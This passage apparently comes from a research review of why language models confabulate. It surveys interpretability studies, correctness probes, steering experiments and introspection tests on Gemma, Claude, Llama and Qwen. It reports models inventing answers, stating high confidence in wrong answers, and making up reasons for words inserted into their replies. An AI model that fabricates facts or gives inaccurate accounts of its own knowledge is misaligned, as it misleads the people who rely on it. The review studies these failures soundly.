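In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2025) looked for such features in Gemma 2 models with 2 and 9 billion weights. They asked the models for facts about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They counted a name as known if the model got at least two facts about it right, and as unknown if it got every fact wrong. They dropped the remaining names, then compared how often each feature was active on known and unknown ones. Of the features that separated the two groups best, one was active on "Michael Jordan", "12 Angry Men" and "Yellow Submarine", and another on "Michael Joordan", "20 Angry Men" and "Turquoise Submarine".

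Steering with these features changed how the chat version of the model behaved. When the researchers raised the unfamiliar-name feature, Gemma 2 2B declined almost all of 100 questions about unknown names, and it also would not say where LeBron James was born. When they removed that feature's direction from the weights, refusals became much rarer. Raising the familiar-name feature reduced refusals only slightly, but it led the model to give 1 August 1994 as the birthday of a nonexistent player called Wilson Brown. The autoencoders were trained on the base model, so post-training apparently tied refusals to a distinction the base model already made.

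The unfamiliar-name feature affects recall as well as refusal. Raising it made the attention heads that fetch facts about a name attend to that name less, even when the name was famous. The model that refused to discuss LeBron James may therefore have had temporary trouble recalling facts about him, as well as a false signal that his name was unfamiliar. The steering was also large, about twice the size of the hidden state, and its effects were weaker in the 9-billion-weight Gemma and in Llama 3.1 8B. When Ferrando and colleagues asked Gemma directly whether it was sure it knew a name, it leaned towards "yes" even for unknown ones, so the internal distinction between known and unknown names had little influence on what the model said about its own knowledge.

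### A default of declining

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) traced a similar mechanism in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model. They built a more readable stand-in for the model out of 30 million features and used it to trace which features contributed to the next word for a given prompt. They then tested the resulting explanation by changing those features in Haiku itself. Tracing gave them a satisfying explanation for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the cases they published are successes.

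When Haiku simply continued the text "Michael Batkin plays the sport of", as a base model would, it wrote "Pickleball", although the name is invented. When a user asked the same thing in a conversation, Haiku replied with an apology that it could find no record of him. Sports-related features still promoted naming a sport, but a group of "can't answer" features outweighed them. Features that are active in almost any conversation with a user switch this group on, so declining seems to be the default. Features for unfamiliar names activate the group more strongly.

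Michael Jordan's name activates features for a known person and a known answer. These suppress the "can't answer" group, and Haiku replies "Basketball". The researchers tested this account by changing the features directly:

| Question | Change | Haiku's reply |
|---|---|---|
| Batkin's sport | Raise "known answer" | A seemingly random sport, such as chess |
| Jordan's sport | Lower "known answer" | Sometimes "Hypothetical" or "Underspecified" |
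| Jordan's sport | Raise "unfamiliar name" | Still no refusal |
| A paper by Josh Batson, one of the study's authors | Raise "known answer" | An invention, where Haiku had declined before |

Most of the results fit the account, but raising the "unfamiliar name" signal should have made Haiku decline to name Jordan's sport, and it did not. The changes also had to be very strong to have interesting effects. Lindsey and colleagues conclude that they have found only part of the mechanism.

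Not every model declines by default. In *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models*, Kazei (2026) put 784 questions to Qwen3-1.7B, including obscure ones about events that its training text probably covered. The model declined 147 questions, all about events after its training. It answered every question about obscure older facts and got about two thirds of them wrong. Kazei looked for a feature that marked fabrication and found none. This model seemed to fabricate when it tried to answer as usual but lacked the fact.

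Kazei also gives a reason for caution about steering. Pushing Qwen's hidden state in a refusal direction made nearly all its replies to questions it had got wrong begin like refusals, but only about a third of them went on to decline. Kazei got the same proportion by forcing the opening words without changing the hidden state. The direction may therefore control how a reply starts and have little to do with doubt about the answer. In Gemma 2 2B, a strong push produced complete refusals 87 per cent of the time, and a gentler one only 30 to 40 per cent. Ferrando's group detected refusals by looking for stock phrases, so some of the replies they counted as refusals may also have gone on to give an answer.

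*HalluSAE* (2026) links some features to wrong numbers and others to one name replacing another. These categories describe an error's content, which is only indirect evidence about its cause. A wrong number, for example, could be a guess or a real number from somewhere else.

### The paper that Karpathy did not write

When Lindsey and colleagues asked Haiku to name a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known deep learning researcher, it answered "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", a famous paper in his field that other people wrote. Karpathy's name had activated several of the same features as Michael Jordan's, though more weakly, and these had suppressed the "can't answer" group. When the researchers weakened the shared features enough, Haiku declined to answer.

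This looks like a failed check, because the mechanism responds to whether the name is familiar, while the question requires knowing something Karpathy wrote. Jack Lindsey, who led the study, later observed that recognizing names seems to operate separately from retrieving facts about them. A familiar name can therefore allow the model to answer even when it has retrieved nothing suitable.

In Moscovitch's theory, a person retrieves something and then compares it with the question and with everything else they know. Haiku's mechanism acts earlier, on the first word of the reply, before there is a title to compare with anything. Its timing is closer to that of Schnider's reality filter, which acts before a person has recognised what a memory contains. But Haiku's mechanism sorts names by familiarity, whereas Schnider's filter checks whether a memory belongs to the present.

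The error also looks like gap-filling. Lindsey and colleagues describe the title as a reasonable guess by a model that was already set to answer. That description is right if Haiku had learned of no paper by Karpathy. If a differently worded question would have produced a real paper of his, there was no gap, and a stronger association displaced the correct answer. In either case, Haiku took a real title it associated with deep learning and attached it to the wrong author, so memory misplacement describes the content of the error quite well.

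More than one of the three categories can therefore explain this answer, just as more than one can apply to a patient. Any false answer from a model that can abstain has passed whatever check the model has, so calling it a monitoring failure does not distinguish it from other errors. The monitoring category becomes useful when the check can be repaired separately from the model's knowledge. Lowering the "known answer" features stopped the false title without supplying a true one, but it also made Haiku's answer about Michael Jordan's sport uncertain. A practical repair would have to depend on what the model can recall about the question, which cannot be determined from the name alone.

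### Invented people and impossible requests

Asking Haiku about Michael Batkin is much like asking a patient about Princess Lolita, except that the researchers could also make the model answer by strengthening its features for a familiar name, which nobody can do with a patient. The result suggests another explanation for the two patients in Bern who answered about half of the invented questions. They may have answered because the names felt familiar, as new items sometimes do to amnesic patients, rather than from an urge to fill gaps. The questionnaire cannot distinguish these explanations because it records only whether the patient gave a substantive answer.

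Some models also remark that a request is suspect but comply anyway. *Refusing the Impossible* (2026) tested 17 models on programming requests that were theoretically impossible or involved things that do not exist. The two oldest models expressed a reservation in 4 per cent of their fabrications, compared with 29 per cent for the three models that fabricated least. The replies with reservations resemble those of HW, who admitted that his story was strange but kept to it.

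The paper suggests that models learn to detect a suspect request before they learn to decline it. This is plausible, but the evidence compares different models rather than one model at successive stages of training. The correlation is also weak and could be due to chance (Spearman's ρ = −0.46, p = 0.06).

### What a probe can detect

Training a probe is a quicker way to test whether hidden states contain any sign of an error than working out the mechanism feature by feature. Researchers collect hidden states from many answers, label each answer right or wrong, and train a small classifier to predict the label from the hidden states. If the classifier succeeds on new answers while the model still states falsehoods, the hidden states may contain a signal that the model does not use.

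Early probes often reached accuracies of 80 to 90 per cent, but it was unclear what they detected. Orgad and colleagues found in 2024 that probes trained on one set of questions transferred poorly to others, and that answer length could indicate which answers were correct. A probe might also use clues in the question itself. For example, it could learn that an older model usually gets questions mentioning 2025 wrong, which requires no information about the model's own state.

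Bhandari, M R and colleagues (2026), in *Generalizable Probes for Detecting Factual Correctness in LLMs*, removed such clues by adding the word "True" or "False" after each answer. Their probe had to predict whether the added word was appropriate. Since right and wrong answers appeared equally often with each word, the length or style of an answer could not help. The researchers trained probes on TriviaQA questions, then tested them on two other collections without further training. The scores for Gemma 2 2B, given here as AUROC, show the difference:

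| What the probe predicted | TriviaQA | HaluEval | PopQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether the answer was right | 0.77 | 0.65 | 0.54 |
| Whether "True" or "False" fitted the answer | 0.76 | 0.74 | 0.65 |

The older kind of probe did almost no better than chance on PopQA, a collection that includes many little-known people and things. The new kind kept much more of its accuracy, scoring between 0.57 and 0.68 on PopQA across three small models. Part of the gap may arise because the two kinds read hidden states at different points in the text. Bhandari and colleagues conclude that models carry a sign of correctness that transfers between collections, though the sign is faint at 0.57.

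Kazei addressed the same problem by comparing each probe with classifiers given only the question. On Kazei's own questions, using Qwen's hidden states improved predictions of which answers were correct by at most about 3 percentage points. For Llama 3.2 3B, the gain was 21 to 25 points on PopQA and TriviaQA, and most of the signal remained when the dataset changed. Model size does not explain the difference, since a larger Qwen model did little better than the small one. Kazei notes that Llama's developers had trained it to decline questions that it tended to answer confidently and wrongly. This kind of training may strengthen the signal, but comparing three model families cannot establish that.

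Even an accurate probe does not show that a model detects its own errors. *Grounding Probes* (2026) found that a model's hidden states could reveal false content when it read text written by other models. A probe may therefore succeed because the text would seem implausible to any competent reader. *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (2025) argues that hidden states mainly reflect whether the model has recalled something, not whether the result is true.

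Probes also work on larger models, so internal signs of error are probably not limited to small ones. In *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation* (2025), a probe on the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.3 scored 0.90 at finding invented names and other details in long answers, while semantic entropy scored 0.71.

### A signal that cannot repair the answer

The claim that models carry an unused error signal is best supported in mathematics. Yuan, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, trained probes on nine models solving problems step by step. In Qwen2.5-3B, hidden states after only the first step predicted whether the final answer would be wrong, with an AUROC of 0.79. A classifier given the text of that step scored 0.59. The model's stated confidence averaged 4.55 out of 5 on wrong solutions and 4.87 on right ones.

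Yuan and colleagues then tried four ways of using the signal to improve accuracy. They steered the model away from the error direction, asked it to revise solutions that the probe had flagged, mixed in hidden states from a correct solution, and used the probe to choose the best of several attempts. None of these helped much, and they conclude that the signal can reveal errors but not correct them.

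The probe was little help in choosing among solutions to the same problem. With twelve attempts at each problem, its choices were right 62 per cent of the time for the 3-billion-weight model, compared with 56 per cent for random choices and 75 per cent for majority votes. At least one attempt was right for 88 per cent of problems. For the 7-billion-weight model, the probe did slightly worse than random. The probe scores about 0.95 when comparing different problems but hardly beats chance when comparing attempts at the same one, so it is probably detecting, in large part, which problems are hard. Difficulty is not the whole explanation, because Yuan and colleagues found higher error scores for wrong attempts than for right ones on the same problem, though the gap was small in their 14-billion-weight model.

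Mixing in hidden states from a correct solution is also a crude test. At equal proportions, it made the smaller model's text incoherent, which reduced accuracy from 65 per cent to zero. Because the mixture damaged the computation, the result does not show whether a more precise change to the error signal would have helped.

*The Knowing-Saying Gap* (2026) reports a similar pattern for mistakes in the earlier steps of a task. A probe could detect the mistakes, but the model's stated confidence did not reflect them. Prompting the model again corrected some wrong solutions but made right ones wrong at about the same rate.

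### Words put in the model's mouth

The information a probe finds in a model's hidden states may differ from what the model itself uses. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2025) tested whether Claude models draw on their own earlier states. The model read a sentence and had to name the word that came to mind. Lindsey replaced its reply with an unrelated word, such as "bread", and then asked the model whether it had meant to say that word or had said it by accident. Claude Opus 4.1 typically answered that it was an accident.

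The model could have reached this answer by rereading the conversation and finding that "bread" did not fit. To test this, Lindsey recorded the hidden state when the model was about to discuss bread and subtracted the average for 100 other words to get a pattern for "bread". He then repeated the experiment with this pattern added to the hidden states before the inserted word. The text was the same, but the model became more likely to accept "bread" as its intended reply. Adding the pattern after the inserted word had no such effect.

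Some models therefore seem to compare a reply with the hidden states that preceded it, which normally contain a prediction of that reply. This monitoring was strongest in Opus 4 and 4.1, the most capable models in the study. But it checks whether the words match what the model was going to say, not whether they are true. If Haiku's hidden states already pointed to the wrong title when it answered the question about Karpathy, this kind of check would not have caught the error.

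When Opus 4.1 accepted the inserted word, it also made up a reason why bread had come to mind. In one case it then withdrew this explanation as too strange. This is close to secondary confabulation, like HW's claim that his children were adopted.

Most follow-up studies in 2026 repeated a companion experiment, in which researchers add a concept to a model's hidden states and ask the model whether it detects an injected thought and, if so, what the thought is about. Opus 4.1 succeeded in about 20 per cent of trials, and none of the commercial models raised a false alarm in 100 trials without an injection. *Latent Introspection* (2026) reproduced the basic result in an open Qwen model with 32 billion weights. In that model, the sign of detection appeared in the middle layers and weakened in the last ones, so the model's answers probably understate what its hidden states contain. *Mechanisms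 of Introspective Awareness*, by Macar, Yang and colleagues, also found no false alarms and reports that detection comes largely from post-training.

Other results are less favourable. *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (2026) found that two large open models could notice that something was unusual but could not reliably identify the injected concept. The most common wrong guess for both was "apple". *Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) accepts that models detect the injection but questions whether this amounts to representing their own state, since sensitivity to any irregularity might be enough. In *Did I See It or Think It?* (2026), a model that processes images often reported an injected concept as something visible in the picture. Noticing only that something is unusual could still help a model to abstain, but it would be of little use for correcting an answer, which requires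 knowing what is wrong with it.

Newer models can sometimes recognise inserted text without any change to their hidden states. In *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*, Wang, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) found that Claude Opus 4.5 detected 9 to 35 per cent of insertions that contradicted its usual preferences, with no false alarms.

Conversation length also matters. Ranjan, Sokratous and Odegaard (2026), in *Reality Monitoring in Large Language Models*, adapted a test of whether people can tell what they imagined from what they perceived. Six open models with at least 12 billion weights either repeated a word the user had supplied or produced their own, and then said which they had done. When asked immediately, they always recognised their own words. When asked only after a whole series of words, with no correction of their mistakes, they recognised 38 per cent of their own words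 and 76 per cent of the user's. The average is 57 per cent, not far above the 50 per cent expected from guessing, so the models mostly tended to attribute words to the user.

People show a similar bias on such tests, but the theory that these mix-ups cause confabulation has limited support. In practice, a model might fabricate a date early in a conversation and later treat it as something the user supplied.

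### Whether models monitor at all

Each new token a language model produces depends on those before it, so later hidden states can contain an assessment of an answer the model has already given. Borrill's claim that a model commits to its output without any checking step is therefore too strong. Kumaran, Patraucean and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested this with Gemma 3 27B in *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors* (2026). The model answered about 7,200 TriviaQA questions, three quarters of them correctly, and then judged whether each of its answers was right.

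When asked to check its answers, Gemma endorsed 98 per cent of the correct ones and 68 per cent of the wrong ones. At these rates, more than four in five of the answers it rejected were wrong, but it rejected far too few. Among the wrong answers, the probability Gemma had assigned to its words did not predict which ones it would reject. The hidden state at the line break just after the answer predicted this very well, with an AUROC of 0.96. That state came before the request to check, so the model had already assessed its answer by then.

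Kumaran and colleagues compare this to the difference between recall and recognition. A person who cannot recall a name may still recognise that a suggested one is wrong. Gilboa's confabulating patients failed at this kind of task. Gemma detects about a third of its errors, but only when asked.

Signals of this kind can also affect whether a model answers at all. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) steered Gemma 3 27B between low and high confidence on questions that it could decline to answer. Abstention fell from 66.5 per cent at the lowest confidence setting to 7 per cent at the highest. *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (2026) found that steering towards low confidence also made Gemma 4 31B abstain more. These results are compatible with the failed repairs in mathematics, because a signal can determine whether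 a model answers without containing the information needed to answer correctly.

The Gemma 4 study also found that a model's reported confidence has more to do with how committed it is to an answer than with whether the answer is right. A check based on reported confidence would therefore miss errors to which the model is strongly committed, like the confident wrong answers that Simhi's group found.

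"Monitoring failure" therefore covers at least two problems. For the 32 per cent of errors that Gemma rejected when asked, a usable sign of doubt existed but had not prevented the answer. For the 68 per cent that it endorsed, either the check failed or there was no sign of doubt to detect. Making the model act on such signs could help with the rejected errors, though it would also lose a few correct answers, and it would not affect the endorsed errors. These proportions come from one model on fairly easy questions, and outside researchers cannot read the hidden states of the leading commercial models to see whether those models differ.

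Kumaran and colleagues also tested whether Gemma's hidden state after a wrong answer could predict whether its second attempt would be right. In effect, this tests whether the hidden state differs between failing to retrieve a learned fact and never having learned it. Gemma's stated confidence and token probabilities did not predict whether the second attempt would be right. The probe on the hidden state scored 0.61, which is better than chance but too weak to sort individual errors into the two groups.

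## Experiments on misplaced knowledge: true associations attached to the wrong question

Gemma 3's hidden states gave only a faint sign of whether the model had once learned a fact that it failed to produce. Researchers have had more success determining whether a wrong answer draws on anything the model has learned about the subject. The dates DeepSeek gave for Kalai's birthday probably drew on nothing about Kalai, whereas Gemma's answer that Roy Keane was Manchester United's longest-serving captain drew on his real connection to the club. If memory misplacement is a separate category, errors like the one about Keane should look different inside the model from guesses and respond to different treatment.

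### Sorting errors by what they depend on

In *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?*, Chi Seng Cheang and colleagues illustrate the idea with two sentences: "Barack Obama studied in the city of Chicago" and "Barack Obama was born in the city of Chicago". Training text links Obama with Chicago so often that a model may complete both sentences with "Chicago". Cheang and colleagues treat the first completion as correct and call the second an associated hallucination, because a real association produced it. If a model that has learned nothing about a woman called Brenda Johnston says she was born in Portland, they call that an unassociated hallucination. The association with Chicago is actually misleading in both Obama sentences, since he studied in Los Angeles, New York and Cambridge, Massachusetts, and taught law in Chicago.

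To sort real errors, the researchers interfered with attention. They stopped the last token of the question, where the model produces its answer, from attending to the person's name, and measured how far the probabilities of the possible next tokens moved:

shift = ½ Σ p ln(p/m) + ½ Σ q ln(q/m)

Here p is a token's probability before the block, q is its probability afterwards, and m is the average of the two. This measure, the Jensen–Shannon divergence, is 0 if nothing changes and 0.69 if the two sets of probabilities have nothing in common. Two invented cases show the contrast:

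| Question | Before the block | After the block | Shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obama's birthplace | Chicago 70%, Honolulu 20%, elsewhere 10% | Chicago 10%, Honolulu 10%, elsewhere 80% | 0.29 |
| Johnston's birthplace | Portland 20%, elsewhere 80% | Portland 15%, elsewhere 85% | 0.002 |

Wrong answers counted as associated if their shift was larger than the average shift for correct answers, and as unassociated otherwise. Some correct answers must also fall below that average, so the rule is strict and probably puts some real associations in the unassociated group.

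The test questions asked for the father, mother, spouse or birth date of people listed in Wikidata, a public database. The researchers left out questions about places because an answer could name a city, a state or a country, so the Obama example only illustrates the idea.

| Answers | Llama 3 8B | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 3,506 | 3,354 |
| Associated errors | 1,406 | 1,284 |
| Unassociated errors | 7,381 | 7,655 |

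About one in six of Llama's errors was associated, and the share depended heavily on how well known the person was, measured by monthly Wikipedia page views. For the least popular third of the scale, Llama's answers were 5 per cent correct, 1 per cent associated errors and 94 per cent unassociated errors. For the most popular, the figures were 52, 14 and 34 per cent. Cheang and colleagues warn that associated errors may be common in practice because users often ask about well-known subjects. That is plausible, but associated errors made up only about 29 per cent of Llama's errors even for the most popular people.

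The shift can also be large for the wrong reason, because the name itself contains clues. A model might guess an Italian first name for the father of someone with an Italian surname. Blocking the surname would change that answer even if the model had learned nothing about the family. Such guesses are probably not the main source of associated errors, because those errors hardly occurred for the least popular people, about whom a model knows little besides the name.

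### Detecting the errors and training a model to decline

Inside Llama, associated errors looked much like correct answers. The hidden states at the person's name were about equally large for both, but in the middle layers they were up to 5 per cent smaller for unassociated errors. By layer 25, the hidden states at the last token had an average similarity of about 0.2 among correct answers and among associated errors, but 0.5 among unassociated errors (1 would mean they all pointed in the same direction). When little information about the person reaches the last token, its hidden state apparently keeps more of the wording that all the questions share.

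This made the associated errors hard to detect. The table gives AUROC scores for Llama, with each detector separating one kind of error from correct answers:

| What the detector used | Associated errors | Unassociated errors |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden state at the last token | 0.69 | 0.93 |
| Hidden state at the person's name | 0.65 | 0.91 |
| Agreement among five sampled answers | 0.62 | 0.84 |
| Attention to the name | 0.58 | 0.92 |
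| Probability of the answer | 0.49 | 0.86 |
| Popularity of the person | 0.48 | 0.87 |

Cheang and colleagues then tried to train Llama to decline to answer. They trained one version on 1,000 unassociated errors and another on 1,000 associated errors, pairing each error with a refusal. Both training sets also included 1,000 correct answers that the model was supposed to keep giving. They tested each version on 200 new questions of each kind.

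| Kind of error used in training | Associated errors declined | Unassociated errors declined |
|---|---|---|
| Unassociated | 28% | 82% |
| Associated | 33% | 23.5% |

The version trained on unassociated errors also declined 29.5 per cent of the questions that Llama had originally answered correctly. It was therefore no more likely to decline questions that had produced associated errors than questions Llama had answered correctly, so it selectively declined only those that had produced unassociated errors.

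### Two kinds of error or one scale?

The refusal results roughly fit a double dissociation, because each version was better at declining the kind of error it had been trained on. But the effect was weak for the version trained on associated errors, which declined 66 of them and 47 of the unassociated ones. That gap is probably not due to chance, but it is too small for the training to count as a working remedy. The detection results fit a double dissociation even less well, because every detector did worse on associated errors.

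Unlike in the case of the invented patient Anna, a stronger crossover here would still be compatible with a single scale. A model generalises best to examples that resemble its training data, so if errors lay along one scale of dependence on the subject, training on errors from either end would work best near that end. The shift in probabilities is such a scale, and the researchers chose where to divide it.

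The labels also build in part of the result, because Cheang and colleagues selected associated errors for their dependence on attention to the subject and then found that this attention mattered for them. They acknowledge this but reply that they also disturbed the hidden states at the name and at the last token, which they had not used for labelling. These disturbances affected associated errors and correct answers in similar ways.

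This reply helps less than it first seems to, because information about the person starts in the hidden states at the name and travels by attention to the last token. An answer that depends on the middle of this route will usually depend on both ends. The selection may also explain some of the poor detection. The probability of a definite answer can drop further when the subject is removed, so the rule tends to pick confident errors, which measures of confidence cannot easily separate from correct answers. The link with popularity is more independent evidence for the division, because page views come from outside the model.

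Another way of dividing errors shows more clearly that different detection methods work better on different kinds of error. *The Map of Misbelief* (Hajji, Bouguerra and Arnez, 2025) compared errors in recalling facts with answers that contradicted or went beyond a text in the prompt. In six open models, semantic entropy and other methods that sample several answers detected recall errors well but generally failed on answers unfaithful to the text. A measure of attention to the text did better on those. However, the two kinds of error came from different sets of questions, which may account for part of the difference.

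### Common facts that displace rare ones

Researchers can control what a model learns and try to produce misplacement on purpose, instead of sorting errors after they occur. *The Law of Knowledge Overshadowing* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025) did this to study what happens when a common association competes with a rarer one that shares most of its wording. For example, when asked for a very famous African researcher in machine learning, a Qwen chatbot named Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian, apparently because the words "machine learning" outweighed "African".

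To control the competition completely, Zhang and colleagues trained models on strings of random tokens. Each string had a part that it shared with others, a distinguishing part and an ending. One ending was between 2 and 100 times as common as its rival. The researchers then gave a model the beginning of a rare string and checked whether it produced the common ending:

relative error rate = share of rare strings given the common ending / share of common strings completed correctly

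This rate rose linearly with the logarithm of the ratio between the common ending's frequency and the rarer one's, so going from 2:1 to 10:1 added as many errors as going from 10:1 to 50:1. The rate rose in the same way with the length of the whole beginning relative to its distinguishing part. For example, one model completed "A famous singer in North Korea is" with Kim Jong Un. Only one of the seven words in that beginning, "singer", distinguishes the question.

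The same pattern appeared when the researchers fine-tuned existing models on invented facts written in ordinary English. In one set, five events took place in Dubai and one in Istanbul, and the models tended to answer "Dubai" for all six. The law fitted to random strings predicted the error rates on such tasks with an average relative error of 8 per cent. False training text cannot explain these mistakes, because every statement was true in the invented world it described.

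Larger models made more of these errors, which Zhang and colleagues attribute to such models' stronger tendency to compress and generalise. This may not hold for current chatbots, because the largest model tested had 13 billion weights and the models came from several families. The fine-tuning also repeated small sets of examples 40 times, which is far from normal training.

A model that has seen a rare string may still not have learned it, in which case the common ending would be filling a gap. The group's proposed remedy provides a partial test. It hides one word of the question at a time, looks for a word the model is neglecting, and then scores each possible answer by how much that word raises its probability:

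new score = ln(probability with the word) − ln(probability without it)

Suppose Bengio's name has a probability of 30 per cent with "African" in the question and 40 per cent without it, while an African researcher's name has 10 per cent with it and 2 per cent without it. The scores are −0.29 and 1.61, so the African researcher is chosen. On questions about the dates of artificial events, this method raised Llama 2 7B's share of exact answers from 41.4 to 65.0 per cent without further training. Asking the model to reason step by step lowered the share to 40.4 per cent. So for at least 23 per cent of the questions, the model had the information needed to give the right date, but another answer had displaced it.

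The method barely changed the same model's accuracy on TriviaQA (56.0 against 56.3 per cent). That would make sense if most errors on ordinary trivia come from ignorance, as Simhi's group found in other small models.

### Details borrowed from the previous sentence

The competing association can also come from the prompt. In *Stochastic Chameleons*, Cheng, Cao and colleagues (2025) put an irrelevant statement before each question. Llama 3 8B normally completed "The original language of A Secret was" with "French", but it answered "Japanese" when the prompt began with "Honda Civic, produced by Honda".

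The researchers combined about 27,600 questions with 3,900 such statements. Llama's accuracy fell only from 47.2 to 43.1 per cent, but 38.3 per cent of its answers changed. The fall in accuracy understates most of the effect because many answers were already wrong. For example, the prompt "The original language of A Hunting Accident was" produced "English" on its own, "Japanese" after a statement about a Toyota, and "Italian" after one about an Italian opera composer. The film is Soviet, so all three answers are wrong.

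Cheng and colleagues call this class-based misgeneralisation. The model takes the class of answer, such as a language, from the question and combines it with a feature, such as Japan, from the irrelevant statement. To check this account, the researchers examined 500 candidate answers that had entered the model's top three only after the statement was added. Of these, 84 per cent belonged to the right class, 82 per cent used a recognisable feature of the statement, and 71 per cent did both.

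The model's layers showed a similar sequence. In one example from Llama, the middle layers favoured the word "languages", later ones favoured "English", and only the last update changed the answer to "Japanese". Information from the question began reaching the last token at about layer 8, and information from the irrelevant statement at about layer 17.

Cheng and colleagues then took 1,000 cases in which the statement had determined the answer and blocked attention to it at layers 17 and 24. In 465 of them, the model switched to an answer based on the question, so it already had the competing answer available. The average probability of the answer taken from the statement fell by 12.4 percentage points, compared with 4.5 points when the researchers interfered at two random layers. But the switch restored the answer the model would have given on its own, which was wrong more than half the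 time.

A true detail that ends up in the wrong answer resembles the merged fairy tales of Gilboa's patients, because in both cases a detail of the right kind comes from the wrong source. The problem persisted in the larger model, with a statement determining about 24 per cent of answers in the 70-billion-weight Llama and 25 per cent in the small one. However, these were all base models, and post-training may make a chatbot better at ignoring irrelevant remarks.

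### The wrong author

Zhang and colleagues also asked DeepSeek-V3 who wrote "Scaling Laws vs Model Architectures". It named Kaplan, who wrote a much better-known paper on scaling laws, when the right answer was Yi Tay. The phrase "scaling laws" apparently outweighed the rest of the title. Claude 3.5 Haiku made the reverse mistake when it started from an author, Karpathy, and credited him with a famous paper by other people.

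Wrong citations are source errors only in a limited sense. The clinical theory of source confusion is about how a patient acquired a memory, whereas a paper's author is another fact about the paper. A model normally has no record of which document it learned that fact from. Wrong citations are therefore consistent with misplaced content, but they cannot test the clinical theory.

### Answers from the wrong year

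Errors of date come closer to what happens in patients, because an outdated answer was once true. Elbadry, Heakl and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Outdated Knowledge in Large Language Models*, compared models' answers with dated lists of everyone who had held a given post. These examples come from Llama 2 7B, whose training data they date to September 2022:

| Question | Model's answer | Right answer | Status of the model's answer |
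|---|---|---|---|
| Who governs Pennsylvania in 2024? | Wolf | Shapiro | In office when the training data ended |
| Who coaches Paris Saint-Germain in 2026? | Tuchel | Luis Enrique | Had already left by then |
| Who owns Dynabook in 2020? | Toshiba | Sharp | Had already sold it by 2020 |
| Who coaches NK Lokomotiva in 2026? | Bilić | Jelavić | Not on the list |

The answer about Pennsylvania reflects missing knowledge, because the training text ended before the change. The answers about Paris and Dynabook are better candidates for misplacement in time, because in each case a successor had taken over before the training text ended. These cases are not conclusive, though, because the model may never have learned of the successor.

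Elbadry and colleagues call answers like the last one "confabulation", which gives the word yet another meaning in AI research. A probe could distinguish such answers from names like Tuchel's with an average AUROC of 0.96. But an answer missing from the list need not be purely invented. Slaven Bilić, a Croatian, once managed Lokomotiv Moscow, so the model may have confused two clubs with similar names, in which case this example of an invented answer is misplaced content.

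To show that a model has learned both the old and the new fact, researchers need to elicit the new one. Hossain, Saha and colleagues (2026), in *Right Knowledge, Wrong Answer*, examined 8,746 changes of office-holder, including heads of state, chief executives and sports coaches. For each change, they compared the probabilities that four base models assigned to the older and newer names. They counted a conflict when the older name was more probable for an undated question such as "Who is the chief executive?" but the newer name was more probable when the question included a suitable date.

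Conflicts made up 4.1 to 10.3 per cent of the changes for which a model could produce the newer name. They explain only a small part of the preference for outdated answers. Llama 3.1 8B favoured the older name in more than half of all changes, but only about 7 per cent of all changes met the test for conflict. In many of the others, the model may not have learned the newer name well enough to produce it.

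Adding one line with the date produced the newer name in 61 to 81 per cent of conflicts. This is partly a result of how Hossain and colleagues defined conflicts, since they selected cases in which a dated question favoured the newer name. In a more informative experiment, they copied the hidden state at the last token of a dated question into the undated version. At the best layer, this switched the preference to the newer name in 72 to 85 per cent of conflicts. The information that selects the newer name is therefore concentrated late in the network.

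A probe trained to recognise conflicts from the undated question scored between 0.47 and 0.66, close to chance. Elbadry and colleagues scored between 0.80 and 0.93 on a different task, predicting which facts had changed after training ended. A model cannot have learned about those changes, so their probe presumably detects signs that a fact is likely to change. When the old and new facts are both in the weights, an outdated answer seems as hard to detect as Cheang's associated errors.

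A model's answer can also depend on the question format. *ViAdminShift* (2026), a test built around Vietnam's 2025 administrative reform, cites evidence that models often choose the current answer from a list but give an outdated one when answering in their own words. Grading only the main answer can miss a wrong date. In *Harnessing Temporal Databases for Systematic Evaluation of Factual Time-Sensitive Question-Answering* (2025), a model correctly stated that the Korean dance Cheoyongmu was on UNESCO's heritage list but dated its inscription to December 2011 instead of November 2009.

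### Three kinds of prompt in GPT-2

If gap-filling and misplacement are different processes, prompts designed to cause each should leave different traces. Korun (2026), in *From Prerequisites to Predictions*, tried this with GPT-2, a 2019 model with 124 million weights. The study used 15 prompts for each of three intended errors:

| Intended error | Example of a prompt |
|---|---|
| Drifting, because the context is too weak | "It is" |
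| Settling on the wrong meaning | "The bank announced record levels of" |
| Lacking any relevant knowledge | "The xenoplasmic refractometry of late-Holocene" |

GPT-2 continued each prompt for 60 tokens, and Korun repeated the experiment 20 times. Only the prompts about missing knowledge stood out, producing tokens with larger input vectors, the fixed lists of numbers that represent tokens before the first layer. The difference was statistically significant in 18 of 20 runs against the ambiguous prompts and in 13 against the weak ones. After correction for multiple comparisons, these counts fell to 14 and 11. No measure reliably distinguished the weak prompts from the ambiguous ones.

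The hidden states showed the opposite pattern. In the last layer they were smallest for missing knowledge in 19 of 20 runs, by about 3 per cent. With so few prompts, the difference was rarely significant. Korun treated each prompt as one observation because the tokens within a continuation depend on each other. Counting every token separately would have made some differences look significant up to 16 times as often.

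The study has three weaknesses that matter here. The prompts about missing knowledge contain rare or invented words, which could lead to rare words in the continuations regardless of what the model has learned. Korun did not check whether the continuations contained the intended errors. The ambiguous prompts also have more than one acceptable reading. GPT-2 continued the sentence about the bank with "deposits", which is sensible, so the failure to separate these prompts is weak evidence about real misplacement.

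Even so, Korun's results agree with Cheang's that missing knowledge leaves the clearest trace. In both studies, hidden states were a few per cent smaller when the model had little relevant knowledge. This also fits the discovery of features that respond to unfamiliar names. The agreement does not extend to misplaced associations. Cheang and colleagues found them hard to distinguish from correct answers, whereas Korun compared two kinds of prompt that may not have produced any.

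### Misplaced in time or only in content?

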